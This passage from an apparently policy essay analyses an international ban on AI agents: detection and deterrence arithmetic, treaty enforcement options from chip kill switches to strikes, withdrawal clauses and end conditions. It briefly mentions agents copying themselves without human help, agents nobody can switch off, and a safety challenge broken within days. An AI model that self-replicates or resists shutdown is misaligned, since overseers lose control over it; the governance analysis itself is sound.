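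The comparison understates the risk of the two-tier regime because it covers only countries in the lower tier. The enforcers could run agents without cheating, and those agents could cause harm too. Fear of losing control would also lower A for any government that took the danger seriously, since a secret programme would have no outside help if something went wrong.

Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic. One is that a state loses S whenever others catch it cheating. If they punish it only half the time, the expected loss falls from 10 to 5, and deterring a state that would gain 5 by cheating then requires a 50% chance of detection instead of 33%. If nobody will ever punish it, a state that is caught is no worse off than if it had complied, even with perfect detection. Baruch fought the veto for this reason, and the lack of reliable punishment is the main weakness of any ban that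 has to bind the United States and China.

The other assumption is that a cheat who is caught keeps nothing. Agents might steal a rival's weapon designs in a week, and the thief would still have them after inspectors closed the programme. In that case the state complies only if p × S is more than A. With a gain of 40 and an 80% chance of detection, S would have to be more than 50, up from 10 under the original assumption. Early detection is therefore worth more than eventual detection, and the Russian and Syrian chemical programmes show how long detection can take.

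### Punishing a state without using agents

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for dealing with a violator. The treaty concerns superintelligence, but a ban on agents could use the same steps, none of which requires anyone to run an agent.

A country that suspects a violation first notifies the accused country, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can order closer monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

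Members may also take Protective Actions without waiting for the council if they have "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, they must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that attacks must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews each action afterwards.

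Sanctions would do little in an emergency, because they take months to have an effect and agents can act within hours. They could still discourage a government that was considering a long secret programme. North Korea is often cited as a warning, because it kept building bombs after the Security Council imposed sanctions following its first nuclear test in 2006.

**Denying chips** is more promising, since so few factories make them. The draft would forbid countries outside the treaty to own large numbers of AI chips. But a state that cheated could keep using its existing chips for years. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. These measures would act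 quickly, but they would also shut down hospitals' AI services and would not reach chips that a government had hidden. Each government would also worry that its rival might use the kill switch in a war unrelated to AI.

**Sabotage** does not depend on agents either. Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges long before useful AI agents existed. People with good AI services could probably do more today, though they would be slower than agents and might need months to get into a well-guarded site.

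**Military force** can destroy a data centre, but a government that expected an air strike could copy its agents elsewhere in advance. A few dozen chips would be enough to keep hundreds of them running. Force would work better against a large programme that needed thousands of chips in one place.

The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In both cases, countries with nuclear weapons attacked one without them. There is no precedent for bombing a weapons programme in Russia, China or the United States, and a president who proposed it would have to consider nuclear retaliation. The promise not to retaliate would do very little to restrain a country whose data centres were being bombed.

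The phrase "imminently intends" makes this more dangerous. In the world Schelling describes, governments would be tempted to bomb a rival that seemed about to rebuild, and the draft would give them a legal argument for doing so.

If inspectors relied on a single test, many of their accusations would be false. Suppose they examine 1,000 sites, ten of which run illegal agents, with a test that detects 80% of guilty sites and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. They will accuse eight guilty sites and about 20 innocent ones, so roughly seven accusations in ten will be false. That error rate is tolerable if an accusation leads to a second inspection, but not if it leads to a missile strike.

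In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world without a treaty in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They think it would be stable only if each country could clearly see its rivals' projects and disrupt them. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. They rate the risk of war there as high, and the risk under an internationally monitored halt as low. The low rating seems to assume that countries would seldom have to enforce the halt, and if they did have to, the result would look much like the world without a treaty.

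The American and Chinese vetoes on the council would also apply to findings of a violation. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions needed only a majority, so no single country had a veto. That version would be fairer to weaker states, but the United States and China would probably be less willing to accept it.

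Against a great power, the most believable punishment may be the one in Schell's argument. If China caught the United States running agents, it could restart its own. Washington would have to take that threat seriously because restarting would be quick and cheap and would not kill anyone. But it would also end or at least suspend the ban, so countries that had kept their promises would lose its protection because of another country's violation.

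### Leaving the treaty

A government that wants agents can also withdraw openly. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its aim. The terms deal mainly with a country that wants to leave early. The table compares some of these agreements with two proposals for AI.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the exit |
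|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer during a war | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | |
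| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. A country that never signed might acquire enough chips for a very large training run and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice the day construction began could resume its own work before the outsider's site opened. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider were able to build advanced AI.

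This reasoning suits a limit on training, which is what Finke had in mind, but not a ban on agents, because an outsider could start thousands of agents on existing chips within hours. A member under attack from them would not wait four months to restart its own agents. It would break the treaty and either apologise later or claim self-defence. A shorter notice period would let it restart them without breaking the treaty, but would give the other members less time to talk it out of leaving.

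A notice period would still be useful in calmer circumstances. If the United States announced in January that it would leave in May, China would have four months to negotiate or prepare. But both would know when agents would become legal again for the United States, and each might be tempted to start a little early.

Scher and colleagues would impose much harsher consequences for leaving. During the 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, it could still face Protective Actions if it worked on superintelligence. They intend this to make the right to leave almost worthless, but accept that it may not work, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

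Finke warns that a treaty that takes away too much sovereignty makes violations more likely. A great power that could leave only by surrendering its chips might refuse to sign, or might sign and then cheat. Easier terms for leaving would at least give the other members a warning. Removing the exit clause would not solve the problem, because international law sometimes lets a country leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a non-member close to overtaking the members in AI might count as such a change.

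### When a ban should end

Supporters of a ban on agents also have to decide whether it should be permanent. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely loosening restrictions. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree to them. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

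A fixed end date is easy to verify but weakens deterrence as it approaches. In the model above, suppose the loss from being caught is only lost cooperation, worth 2 units for each year the treaty has left. At the start, with five years left, S is 10, and deterring a gain of 5 requires a 33% chance of detection. With one year left, S is 2, and deterring the same gain requires a 71% chance. The gain might shrink as well, since rivals would soon have agents of their own. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.

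The members could instead wait for evidence that agents are safe, but each kind of evidence has problems:

- **A record without accidents** would prove little, because nobody would be running agents outside the test sites. Somebody who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident on purpose.
- **A panel of experts** could judge the remaining risk. Governments might disagree with it about how to weigh unemployment against extinction, or about how cautious to be.
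- **Attack tests** can mislead. Finke describes one AI system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts in the sense that no tester broke it on all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
- **Mathematical guarantees** would be the most convincing, but many developers consider them out of reach for capable systems.

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the agreement. They would first want years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, which they think could take decades. They also acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

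How long a ban should last also depends on what it covers. Finke suggests that a rule against a specific dangerous ability, such as an agent's ability to copy itself without human help, might need no conditions for loosening it, because the rule would already describe the danger. A ban on agents that nobody can switch off could be permanent for the same reason. A ban that also covered payroll software and household assistants would forbid many harmless agents in order to stop the dangerous ones, and governments would need a way to narrow it as they learned to tell which were harmless.
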